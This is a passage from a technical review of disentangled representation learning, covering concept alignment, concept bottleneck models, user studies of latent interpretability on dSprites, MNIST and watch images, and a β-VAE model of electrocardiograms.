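A method can also recover well-defined factors that people cannot interpret. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that this often happens with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

Whitney gives the example of the stock market, where the best and most independent variable for predicting share prices might be a complicated blend of public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. The most disentangled code would then represent this blend with a single latent. People would find three latents, one for each component, easier to understand, although that code would be less disentangled.

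In a second, deliberately absurd example, each pixel in a set of videos changes hue by an amount proportional to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would follow this rule, but most of Whitney's readers would find a table of English names and colour changes easier to use.

Whitney thinks that disentanglement and interpretability go together for pictures and sounds because people are very good at working out what produces them and already think about them in separate factors. The same may not be true of share prices. But the stock-market case is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because people can learn to use a variable that blends several factors. Consumer confidence is itself an index that statisticians compute from survey answers, and economists treat it as one thing. However, someone first had to define the index and teach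 it to others, which training a model does not do.

### Concept alignment

Marconato and colleagues turn the worry about human concepts into a definition. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each factor that the person understands, and a display of the model's latents. If turning the colour knob moves a latent in a way that the person can follow, the person can transfer the name "colour" to that latent. A code is *aligned* if each latent $M_j$ that the person is supposed to understand has the form

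$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big).$$

Here $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one factor that latent $j$ encodes, $\mu_j$ is the function that turns the factor into the latent, and $N_j$ is independent noise. The definition rules out mixing, so changing the other factors doesn't change the latent as long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed. It also requires the function to be monotonic, which means that as the factor rises, the latent averaged over the noise either always rises or always falls.

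Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is stricter than disentanglement. The difference matters to a user. Suppose a disc comes in four sizes, and a latent stores sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the values 3, 1, 4 and 2. The latent depends only on size, and size can be read from it exactly. If no other latent tracks size, its MIG gap is a perfect 1, and so is its DCI Disentanglement score when the predictor is a random forest. But when a user raises the latent from 1 to 4, the disc goes through sizes 2, 4, 1 and 3.

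A trained VAE is unlikely to shuffle a factor this badly. Its decoder receives noisy values, so neighbouring values have to produce similar pictures or reconstruction suffers. A latent that rises and then falls as a factor increases is more plausible, and it can still have a perfect DCI Disentanglement score. Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. A disentanglement score can detect mixing, and for monotonicity they suggest a rank correlation between how much a factor changes and how much the latents change in response.

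They also ask whose factors count. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people could describe, but almost everyone understands redness, which is not one of those causes. On this account, the latents should be aligned with a particular person's concepts, so a doctor and a patient will need different latents. A code could therefore match the generating factors perfectly without being aligned with anyone's concepts.

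In another respect, alignment is more lenient. A person may understand "position" from two latents that mix the horizontal and vertical coordinates if the mixture is simple enough, but latents that mix nose shape with sky colour are harder to understand. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks of latents, each matched with a block of concepts, and suggest user studies to find out which mixtures people understand. Alignment also doesn't have to hold everywhere. If a model classifies apples as ripe or unripe, its colour latent has to match the user's idea of red, but how it represents blue hardly matters.

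### Models trained on named concepts

Someone who wants latents with names people understand could choose the names first. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the outcome from those concepts. To train one, people have to label the concepts in many examples.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, compared this approach with two others on dSprites and Shapes3D. One was a weakly supervised VAE, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. The other extracts concepts from the hidden layers of a network already trained on the final task. They measured how accurately each method predicted the concepts, using boosted trees to predict them from the VAE's latents.

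The bottleneck model and the VAE both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to get above 60% average accuracy, although the bottleneck model needed fewer overall. The extraction method used only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the available labels, but its success depended on the network's original task. It recovered shape well from a network trained to identify shapes. Its accuracy fell when the network only had to tell hearts from other shapes, and fell further when the task depended on a yes-or-no combination of shape and size.

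The most important result for disentanglement is that the VAE learned the other three concepts markedly less well when position was *loud*, the study's term for a concept that changes the picture a lot. The bottleneck model's accuracy changed much less. Position was loud in a version of dSprites where the shape could take four widely spaced positions along each axis, and the comparison version used four adjacent positions. The reconstruction term in VAE training depends most on whatever changes the most pixels, but a person trying to understand a decision may care more about a small mark.

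The study does not show whether the VAE's latents were well separated, because its trees predicted each concept from all the latents together, which measures only how informative the latents are. It also involved no users, so it provides evidence about whether named concepts can be obtained from the latents but not about users' understanding.

Labels do not guarantee clean concepts either. As Kazhdan and colleagues explain, if the listed concepts are not enough for the task, a bottleneck model either predicts badly or encodes other information in its concept values. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats agreement with human concepts as a major challenge without labels, but is too optimistic in treating it as automatic in models trained on labelled concepts.

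Researchers call the second outcome *concept leakage*. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns shape and size from fully labelled dSprites images in which the shape is always in the centre. In the test images, the shape is near the top-right or bottom-left corner. A new predictor that receives only the model's "shape" and "size" values can predict the corner better than chance, so those values also carry information about position.

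Marconato and colleagues prove that an aligned code cannot leak in this way. This is the best reason to pursue disentanglement even when labels exist, since separation preserves what the concept names mean. GlanceNets, which Marconato and others proposed in 2022, combine the two by training a VAE with some concept labels so that its latents are both separate and monotonic. The general problem remained open, however. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) listed completely disentangling neural networks, even with supervision, among the field's ten main challenges.

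### When a latent deserves a human name

A close match between a latent and a set of labels is a weak reason to name the latent after them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human concept in every case. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word for it, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

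*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact criterion for when a model's variable matches a person's concept. A variable matches the person's concept of size if every change that raises the person's judgement of size also raises the variable. The amounts need not match, since units are arbitrary. The criterion is demanding because it also covers changes that alter other properties. In the earlier disc example, the mixed latent $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ rises when a disc grows and nothing else changes. But if the disc grows by 1 and dims by 2, then $u_1$ changes by $(1-2)/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$, so it fails the criterion for "size". The criterion therefore rules out mixed latents as well as latents that fall when size rises. Nobody can try every possible change, so in practice a latent's name is a hypothesis that people should keep testing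 on new examples.

Ordinary words can also be too vague to specify what a factor means. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* notes that "size" may mean physical size, file size or population size, depending on the application. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that several translations between a model's concepts and a person's can fit equally well, including one that swaps opposites, so a further step is needed to choose between them.

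A latent without a name may still be interpretable. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can learn a machine's concepts, and they cite a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The study is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it shows that the missing word is sometimes the only obstacle. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a useful new word should be general enough to reuse, precise enough to be informative, and possible for the learner to understand. A word for Whitney's stock-market blend might meet these criteria.

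A latent that a person can't name may also mean that their list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for such gaps by comparing interpretable models trained on human concepts with representations that large models learned without those concepts. When they added a missing concept to the interpretable model, its representation matched the large model's more closely.

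### One latent at a time

Even when each latent has a clear meaning, a representation can be hard to understand if it has too many of them. Barbiero and colleagues observe that nobody can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, however clear each one is. Lipton similarly argues that a large linear model may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, despite the reputation of linear models for transparency. Disentanglement doesn't limit the number of latents, which depends on the data, and a photograph of a face has many factors. But few questions involve all of them. To find out whether a model registers hair length, a person needs one latent of a disentangled code, but may need every latent of a mixed one. Separation therefore becomes more valuable as the number of latents grows, even though the whole code becomes harder to understand.

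Interactions between latents are more awkward. Ross and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which holds that people find interacting elements harder to understand when someone explains them separately. A latent traversal does exactly that. Ross and colleagues built a data set of curves that provides a clear case:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The factors are the slope $z_1$ and intercept $z_2$ of a line, and the amplitude $z_3$, frequency $z_4$ and phase $z_5$ of a wave. A code that stores exactly these five numbers is perfectly disentangled. Yet changing the frequency does almost nothing when the amplitude is close to zero, and alters the whole curve when the amplitude is large. A person who studied one traversal of the frequency would learn only its effect at one amplitude. Better displays can help. Ross and colleagues let users move several latents and immediately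 see the result, but users are then no longer understanding one latent at a time.

Orientation causes a different difficulty, because an object turned by 359° looks almost the same as one that has not turned at all. Any single latent that varies continuously around the full circle must take the same value at two different orientations. Two latents together can give every orientation its own pair of values, for example $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle. Both depend on orientation alone, so the code is still disentangled. But neither is monotonic, and $\cos\theta$ has the same value at 30° and 330°, so a person has to read the two together, as one of Marconato and colleagues' blocks. MIG would give this sensible arrangement a gap of zero.

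In dSprites, how orientation affects the image depends on the shape. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, but a heart needs a full turn. The same change in an orientation latent can therefore visibly rotate a heart but leave a square looking the same.

### From the latents to the decision

A person who understands every named latent may still misunderstand the decision. Barbiero and colleagues require that the concepts fully determine the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the answer. Disentanglement alone does not ensure this, since the predictor may also use unnamed latents, and the named ones may leak information about other factors. Traversals can miss this leakage because they show how a latent affects the decoder's output, while the decision depends on what the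 encoder computes from an input.

Interpretability also depends on the predictor, since clear inputs do not make a deep network's calculations clear. Lipton uses *decomposability* to mean that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. Disentangled latents could meet this requirement for the inputs, and a simple weighted sum could meet it for the parameters and calculations. But the weights can still mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who knows exactly what "vaccinated" means could still draw the wrong conclusion from either version of the model.

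The best reason to think that clear latents make a model's decisions easier to understand is that people can spot a bad rule when its inputs are clear. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put them in danger. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk can object, but would probably never find the same rule if it were spread over twenty mixed latents.

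*Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes how a user of a concept bottleneck model can replace a wrong concept value with the right one and get a new prediction. A user can correct a disentangled code in the same way only if they know which value to enter, so the latent needs a known scale as well as a name.

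## Experiments on whether disentangled latents are easier to interpret

If separate factors are easier to understand, people should do better with a disentangled code than with an entangled one. Ross and colleagues tested this with a task they call interactive reconstruction. The user sees two pictures generated by the same decoder from different codes, and tries to make one match the other by moving sliders, one for each latent. A user who knows what each slider does can set them one after another instead of having to search.

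The first experiment used dSprites and the curves that combine a straight line with a wave, which Ross and colleagues named Sinelines. On each data set, they compared three models with five latents. One was an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild its inputs with no penalty on the latents, and another was a VAE. In the third, the sliders controlled the true factors. For Sinelines, this model was the formula that generates the curves, and for dSprites it was a decoder trained to draw pictures from the true factors.

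Fifteen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the puzzles for each data set. Each worker tried all three models in random order, with five targets per model. A match required 90% agreement, which for a curve meant at most 6 of its 64 points could be off by more than 0.5. Workers could skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort. The completion rate is the share of targets they matched.

| Data set | Model | DCI Disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty rating (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
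|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

On both data sets, completion rates rose with the disentanglement score. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000006 on dSprites and 0.00002 on Sinelines). But the true factors were given, not learned, so the comparison shows how much people could gain from a perfectly disentangled code. Even with the true factors, people failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets.

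### The gain without labels

The VAE's results better indicate what training can achieve without labels. Its users matched a share of targets 36 percentage points higher than the autoencoder's users did on dSprites (p = 0.0009) and 29 points higher on Sinelines (p = 0.002).

Neither comparison meets the standard that Ross and colleagues set. They ran 435 statistical tests across their experiments, so they used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 435 to get about 0.00011. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it is strict, and missing the threshold doesn't show that an effect is absent. Both results would have been significant if these had been the only two comparisons planned, and they point in the same direction. The gain is probably real, but the study doesn't establish it.

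The other measures are less consistent. On dSprites, users found the VAE almost as difficult as the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues also added up the difference between picture and target over the whole time a person spent trying. On this measure, the VAE did slightly worse than the autoencoder on dSprites (60.1 against 55.8, in thousands) but much better on Sinelines (59.6 against 163.5).

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to disentanglement, because the VAE's penalty also affects the spread of its latents. Each slider ran from the lowest to the highest value its latent took on held-out data. If an autoencoder's latents have gaps or a few extreme values, long stretches of a slider may produce strange pictures, which would make the puzzle harder even if each latent tracked a single factor. Ross and colleagues did not compare the true factors with a rotation of them, which would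 have been a cleaner test.

One user in their pilot study happened to encounter something close to such a rotation. Two of the sliders for the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, so each mixed horizontal with vertical position. Marconato and colleagues suggested that people might understand a simple mixture of two coordinates. The user did work out what the sliders did, but found them confusing and had to experiment more than with the true factors. This was only one person, and the diagonal movement was also nonlinear, but it suggests that even a mixture of closely related factors is harder to understand than the factors themselves.

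### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows its true factors, so Ross and colleagues could not compute disentanglement scores. They compared five models, with 15 people assigned to each. Each person worked with only one model and seven targets. A match now required 75% overlap between the two digits.

| Model | Completion rate | Difficulty rating (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
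|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

InfoGAN is a disentangling method that trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. The last model in the table was trained with the digit labels. Its users could choose the digit with a row of buttons and then adjust the handwriting with five sliders. They therefore had one more control than users of the other models, and that control set the most visible property of the image.

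This label-assisted model did best. Its advantage over the autoencoder in completion rate had a p-value of 0.0006, which again misses the strict threshold, but its advantage in total error passes it. The plain VAE, which had done much better than the autoencoder on the synthetic data, was no better here.

The important comparison for unsupervised disentanglement is between the β-TCVAE and the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues give no exact p-value for it, but the means and standard deviations they report are enough for an estimate:

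$$t \approx \frac{0.62 - 0.38}{\sqrt{(0.26^2 + 0.23^2)/15}} \approx 2.7.$$

With 30 people in the two groups, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but roughly a hundred times the threshold Ross and colleagues adopted. The β-TCVAE's mean total error was slightly higher (16.0 against 15.7) because of a few extreme cases, but its median was lower (10.5 against 14.5). Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data more interpretable. For methods that don't use labels, the evidence for this is promising but not conclusive.

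Ross and colleagues may have made the differences look smaller than they were by keeping only people who had matched at least one of the seven targets. They used this filter partly because some participants had not noticed the buttons, and they needed 156 participants to get 105. With ten sliders, only 42% of the autoencoder's users passed, compared with 88% for the label-assisted model. The filter therefore removed more of the people who had failed completely on the autoencoder, which raised its average.

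The versions with ten sliders also give evidence on whether separation matters more as the number of latents grows. Out of seven targets, the median number matched fell from three to one with the autoencoder, the lowest possible result after the filter, and rose from five to six with the label-assisted model. But the average completion rates barely changed, and of all these changes only the rise in the autoencoder's total error, from 15.7 to 47.8, came near significance (p = 0.002).

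### How people solved the puzzles

Users could complete the task without understanding the latents, by moving each slider in turn until the displayed agreement stopped rising and then repeating the cycle, so the completion rate doesn't measure understanding. To find out what people were doing, Ross and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud while they worked with three of the MNIST models.

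The students used this kind of search when they couldn't make sense of the sliders. One said it took less mental effort than trying to understand them and left enough attention to hold a conversation. When students understood a slider, they could tell in advance which way to move it. In the larger experiments, users of the true-factor and label-assisted models improved most consistently from early to later targets, while users of the autoencoder sometimes got worse.

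The students could also type names for the sliders. On average, only a fifth of them could name any given latent of the five-slider autoencoder. For the label-assisted model, students working separately often chose similar names for the same latent, such as "Rotation" and "rotate". The names for the β-TCVAE's latents were more mixed. One student called a latent "3-5-6" and another called it "3-5-blob", apparently because moving the slider turned one digit into another. The β-TCVAE had evidently not separated the digit from the handwriting.

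All ten students found the label-assisted model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and eight said the same of the β-TCVAE. This is better evidence of understanding than the completion rates, because a lucky search wouldn't lead different people to the same names. But every student mentioned the ability to choose the digit, which came from the labels. Nobody claimed to understand all the latents, even for the label-assisted model. Students rated their understanding of that model at 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten.

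### A smaller space to search

Ross and colleagues consider the objection that some models were easier only because they could generate fewer images. The same decoder generates both the target and the user's image, so every target is reachable. If a decoder can produce only a few kinds of digit, a user moving the sliders at random will soon find a match. Heavily penalised models do tend to lose detail, and the β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error on MNIST.

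Besides the evidence from the students, they point to two results. The label-assisted model reconstructed digits better than the β-TCVAE, so its users presumably had more pictures to search through, yet they did better. On Sinelines, the true-factor model could produce every curve exactly and still had the highest completion rate. They accept that the size of the search space may explain part of the results, but think it matters more how understandable the space is.

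The reply works for true factors on Sinelines. It is weaker for the label-assisted model, whose digit buttons would speed up even a random search, and it doesn't cover the unsupervised methods. In every comparison between an autoencoder and a VAE or β-TCVAE, on all three data sets, the model with the higher completion rate also had the higher reconstruction error. These comparisons would be the evidence that disentanglement helps without labels, but a smaller search space could explain at least some of each result.

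In interactive reconstruction, a code that contains less information may have the advantage, which is the opposite of the usual worry about informativeness. A matched comparison would deal with both problems.

### Guessing the value of one latent

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test. They showed people a picture and asked whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high. In one version, people could refer to latent traversals, and in the other, to three groups of example pictures in which the latent was low, medium or high. Each person answered ten questions per model, two for each latent, and guessing would get 33% of them right.

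This test found no clear difference between the models. With the grouped pictures on dSprites, people were right 61% of the time for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the true factors. On Sinelines, the autoencoder scored highest, with 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the true factors. None of the differences passed the strict threshold. People's confidence in their answers and their feeling that the latent made sense were also almost the same for every model.

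The think-aloud sessions help explain this. People looked for the group that most resembled the picture rather than trying to work out what the latent meant. This was easy with some of the autoencoder's groups on Sinelines, because the curves within them were so similar. But some of the true factors are very hard to judge from still pictures, including circular ones such as rotation and phase, and the frequency of a wave with a small amplitude. Accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope but about chance for rotation and phase.

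Ross and colleagues conclude that the guessing task measures interpretability poorly. They had designed it as a baseline that went against their own principles, since it shows latents separately and gives feedback only after each answer. But they judged both tasks by whether the true factors scored better, having assumed that those factors were more interpretable. They chose interactive reconstruction partly because it gave the expected result on synthetic data, so that result isn't independent evidence that disentanglement helps. The MNIST experiment is more independent, because they chose the task before running it.

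The guessing task is also closer to the original promise that a person could look at one latent and know what it stands for. The failures on rotation, phase and frequency occur where factors are circular or interact. Anyone learning about a model from still traversals would have the same trouble, so these failures are not just faults in the test. Together, the two tasks suggest that people can learn to use separate factors by moving them and watching the result, but that separation helps much less when they only look at pictures.

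### A computed measure of interpretability

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers compute a stand-in for interpretability instead. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Ervin Dervishaj and colleagues did this for recommender systems. They trained five models on four data sets, covering films, children's books, music and local businesses. The models included a β-VAE and MacridVAE, which is designed to separate a user's different interests. They found that more disentangled codes were more interpretable, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95.

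The experiment had no human participants, so its result depends on how the researchers measured interpretability. They first needed true factors, which these data sets lack. For three of the data sets, they sorted the 100 most popular tags or categories into 20 clusters and treated each cluster as a factor. A user had a factor if at least half of the items the user had chosen belonged to its cluster. For the children's books, they used readers' bookshelves in a similar way. For each factor, they then trained boosted decision trees to predict from a user's code whether the user had it.

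Both measures come from these same classifiers. For DCI Disentanglement, they used the trees' own importance scores for each latent. For interpretability, they estimated importance with LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and averaged the results over users. They then calculated how much the lists of important latents differed between pairs of factors. This interpretability score is high when different factors depend on different latents, which is very close to the definition of disentanglement.

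With two factors, one can show how close the two measures are. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lists of importances for the two factors, each adding up to one, and let $m = (a+b)/2$ be their average. The interpretability score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(a,b) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(b),$$

where $H$ is entropy with logarithms to base 2. Now pick one of the factors by tossing a coin, and then pick a latent with a probability equal to its importance for that factor. The divergence is the mutual information between the factor and the latent. It can therefore also be written as the one bit of uncertainty about the coin toss, minus the uncertainty that remains once the latent is known:

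$$\mathrm{JS}(a,b) = 1 - \sum_i m_i\, H\!\left(\frac{a_i}{a_i+b_i},\, \frac{b_i}{a_i+b_i}\right).$$

The right-hand side equals DCI Disentanglement for two factors. For example, if $a$ = (0.9, 0.1) and $b$ = (0.1, 0.9), both scores are 0.53.

In the actual study, the scores can differ because there were more than two factors and because LIME and SHAP estimate importance differently from the trees. But we should expect a positive correlation even if disentanglement does nothing for human understanding. The correlation mainly shows that different ways of estimating importance give roughly similar results for the same classifiers. Dervishaj and colleagues caution that an interpretable representation does not necessarily make the whole model or its recommendations interpretable.

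The study also found no consistent relation between disentanglement and recommendation accuracy. The correlation was significant when each data set was analysed across models, but not when each model was analysed across data sets. This counts against both the claim that disentanglement improves recommendations and the common worry that it makes them worse. MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on all four data sets but had the highest disentanglement score on only one. PureSVD, a simple matrix method that isn't designed to disentangle anything, scored highest on two of the others. All the disentanglement scores were low, with none above 0.30, so the study provides little evidence about well-disentangled codes.

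Dervishaj and colleagues also failed to reproduce the disentanglement scores in an earlier paper by Preksha Nema and others. That paper gave the β-VAE a score of 0.745 on films and 0.484 on children's books, but Dervishaj and colleagues got 0.188 and 0.105. On films, the β-VAE had scored about twice as high as an ordinary VAE in the earlier paper, while in the new study the two were almost equal. The original code was not available, and the teams differed in how they processed the ratings and chose the number of latents, so it isn't clear which scores are more accurate. When researchers have to construct the true factors themselves, the scores may depend heavily on how they do it.

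### Naming the parts of a watch

Apart from some work with clinicians, few researchers have tested disentangled latents on people since 2021, and the studies that exist do not compare a disentangled code with an equally informative entangled one. The most useful study comes from marketing. Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar (2024), in *Generative Interpretable Visual Design*, trained a model on photographs of 6,187 watches from Christie's auctions. The training loss penalises dependence between latents, as in a β-TCVAE, but the model must also predict facts that an auction catalogue already contains, so nobody had to label what the watches looked like. They tried all 31 combinations of five such facts and kept the one whose codes agreed best across random seeds, using the method of Duan and colleagues. That combination was brand, approximate date and type of movement.

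The model learned six latents that visibly changed the picture. In a survey, 99 people looked at rows of images in which only one latent varied and identified which part of the watch changed. The table gives the share who agreed, for this model and for a version trained on the images alone.

| Latent | With catalogue facts | Images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dial colour | 80% | 81% |
| Dial size | 76% | 78% |
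| Strap colour | 88% | 90% |
| Rim colour | 79% | 42% |
| Dial shape | 87% | 49% |
| Knob size | 70% | 56% |
| Average | 80% | 67% |

The paper's text gives the first model's average as 86%, but its tables give 80%. The catalogue facts made no difference to three of the latents and a large difference to the others. This supports the idea that weak, indirect labels can help a model find factors that people recognise. It also shows that training without any labels can find some of these factors in real photographs.

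In a second survey, 300 people compared pairs of watches that differed in only one latent and chose the pair that looked more similar. Their choices matched the distances on the model's scale 85% of the time on average, with a low of 68% for dial shape. For most of these latents, the scale roughly fits what people see, which most studies don't test.

The surveys don't show whether disentanglement was responsible, because both versions in the table were disentangling models. Sisodia and colleagues also trained a plain autoencoder and a plain VAE. They report that they could interpret none of the autoencoder's latents and that the VAE's were entangled, but they judged this themselves rather than asking the respondents. Respondents also saw a labelled diagram of a watch's parts throughout the survey, which gave them the vocabulary. The American Marketing Association's *This Deep Learning Method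 Unlocks New Possibilities for Segment-Specific Product Design* (2026) says the method ensures that people can interpret the characteristics, which is too strong given that three in ten respondents did not agree about the knob.

Other surveys collect opinions about explanations. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) separates the codes of models that link images with text into latents with names such as "printer" and "grandfather". It includes three small surveys, with 23, 22 and 21 participants. People chose between two explanations of an image, picked the concepts relevant to it, and rated how well descriptions fitted it. These answers can show whether a name suits a picture, but not whether someone who knows the name could predict what the model will do.

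### Learning what a latent does to an outcome

One experiment did test people's predictions. In *Evaluating Designer Learning and Performance in Interactive Deep Generative Design* (2023), Chaudhari and Selva asked 42 engineering students to design a lattice that was light but stiff in the vertical direction. The students could change ten features of a design. Five had names and exact definitions, such as the number of horizontal lines or triangles. The other five were unnamed latents of a VAE with its KL term multiplied by ten, as in a β-VAE. Afterwards, the students predicted whether increasing a feature would raise, lower or barely change the stiffness or the weight. This comes closer than the other studies to testing whether people understand how a latent affects a result they care about.

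Training was designed to tie one unnamed latent to stiffness and another to weight, so both had a strong effect. Students still answered more questions correctly about horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines than about these two latents, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p < 0.001). They did not do as well on the other two named features, triangles and points where three lines meet. Chaudhari and Selva conclude that people learn named features better only when the features have a strong effect on the outcome. Their own table makes this doubtful, since it lists both triangles and horizontal lines as having a strong effect on weight and none on stiffness. They also mention the simpler explanation that single lines are easier to recognise than shapes made of several lines.

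The study does not measure how disentangled the latents were or compare them with an entangled code. It therefore shows the advantage of familiar, named features over learned ones, not the effect of disentanglement. Still, it suggests that a strong penalty on the latents may not be enough to make them interpretable, because the penalty doesn't provide the names or prior knowledge that people have for features like "vertical lines".

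How students used the features also mattered. In one task they adjusted features by hand, one at a time, while in another they chose only the size of the change and an algorithm adjusted five features at once. They knew less about the effect of vertical lines after the task with the algorithm (p = 0.03), and possibly less about the effect of horizontal lines (p = 0.08). This fits the results of interactive reconstruction, where people learned by moving the sliders themselves.

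As a third option, the students could ignore the features and draw the lattice line by line. On average, this produced the best overall set of designs, significantly better than letting the algorithm adjust the features (p = 0.008). The lattice was easy to draw because it had only nine points to connect. Chaudhari and Selva expect automatic help to be more valuable for designs that nobody could draw by hand.

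## Disentangled latents at work in medicine and biology

Models that read electrocardiograms are among the strongest candidates for a practical use of disentangled codes. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A normal beat has a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a broad T wave as the lower chambers recover. Cardiologists already describe beats by separate properties, such as the height of a wave or the PR interval (the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex). A VAE that gave each property its own latent would match how cardiologists describe beats.

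Deep networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and risk of death from an ECG, but doctors can't see which features of the trace a prediction depends on. If a model could predict equally well from a few dozen interpretable latents, doctors could check what it responds to.

### From a heartbeat to a prediction

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, built such a system from 1.17 million ECGs recorded at a Boston hospital and 2.2 million from primary care in Brazil. They first reduced each recording, usually ten seconds long, to one typical beat. Software lined up the beats and took the median voltage at each moment in each of eight leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. This left 4,096 numbers per recording and removed much of the noise, along with information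 about rhythm.

A β-VAE with 256 latents then learned to compress and rebuild these beats. Training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}[\log p(x|c)] - \beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big) - C\big|,$$

with β = 10. The usual β-VAE pushes the KL term towards zero, whereas this version pushes it towards a target $C$ that rises from zero during training. At first the latents can carry very little, so the model should use them for the changes that matter most to the reconstruction. As $C$ grows, it can add finer details, ideally in new latents and without disturbing the old ones. With a final $C$ of 250 nats (a unit of information), 80 latents carried an appreciable amount, and the rebuilt beats typically differed from the originals by 0.006 millivolts.

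The simplest way to predict age from these latents is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{80} w_i c_i,$$

where training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression turns the sum into a probability. Each product $w_i c_i$ is one latent's contribution to one patient's prediction. If a latent has a weight of 2 years and the patient's value is 1.5, it adds three years to the predicted age.

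A doctor can find out what that latent stands for by looking at a traversal. Patlatzoglou and colleagues moved one latent from −5 to 5 with the others set to zero, and plotted the beats that the decoder produced. If only the PR interval gets longer, the doctor can tell that the model predicts an older age for this patient partly because of a long PR interval. The curves at the ends of the range should be read with some caution. The VAE's penalty pulls the latents towards a standard Gaussian, so few patients should have such extreme values.

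### The price in accuracy

Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared several predictors on the Boston patients. The table gives the AUC for sex and for death within five years. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Input | Average error in age (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
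| Deep network | Ten-second recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network | Typical beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network | Beat rebuilt by the VAE | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | 80 latents | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum | 80 latents | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 80 latents | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The weighted sum is clearly less accurate than the best deep network on every task, and the rows in between show how much accuracy is lost at each step. For age, the error grows by 2.54 years in total. Reducing the recording to one beat adds 0.10 years, the VAE's compression adds 0.73, and using the latents instead of the rebuilt beat adds 0.05. Replacing the small neural network with a weighted sum adds the remaining 1.66 years, about two-thirds of the total. That last step also accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 lost for sex and 0.05 of the 0.11 lost for death.

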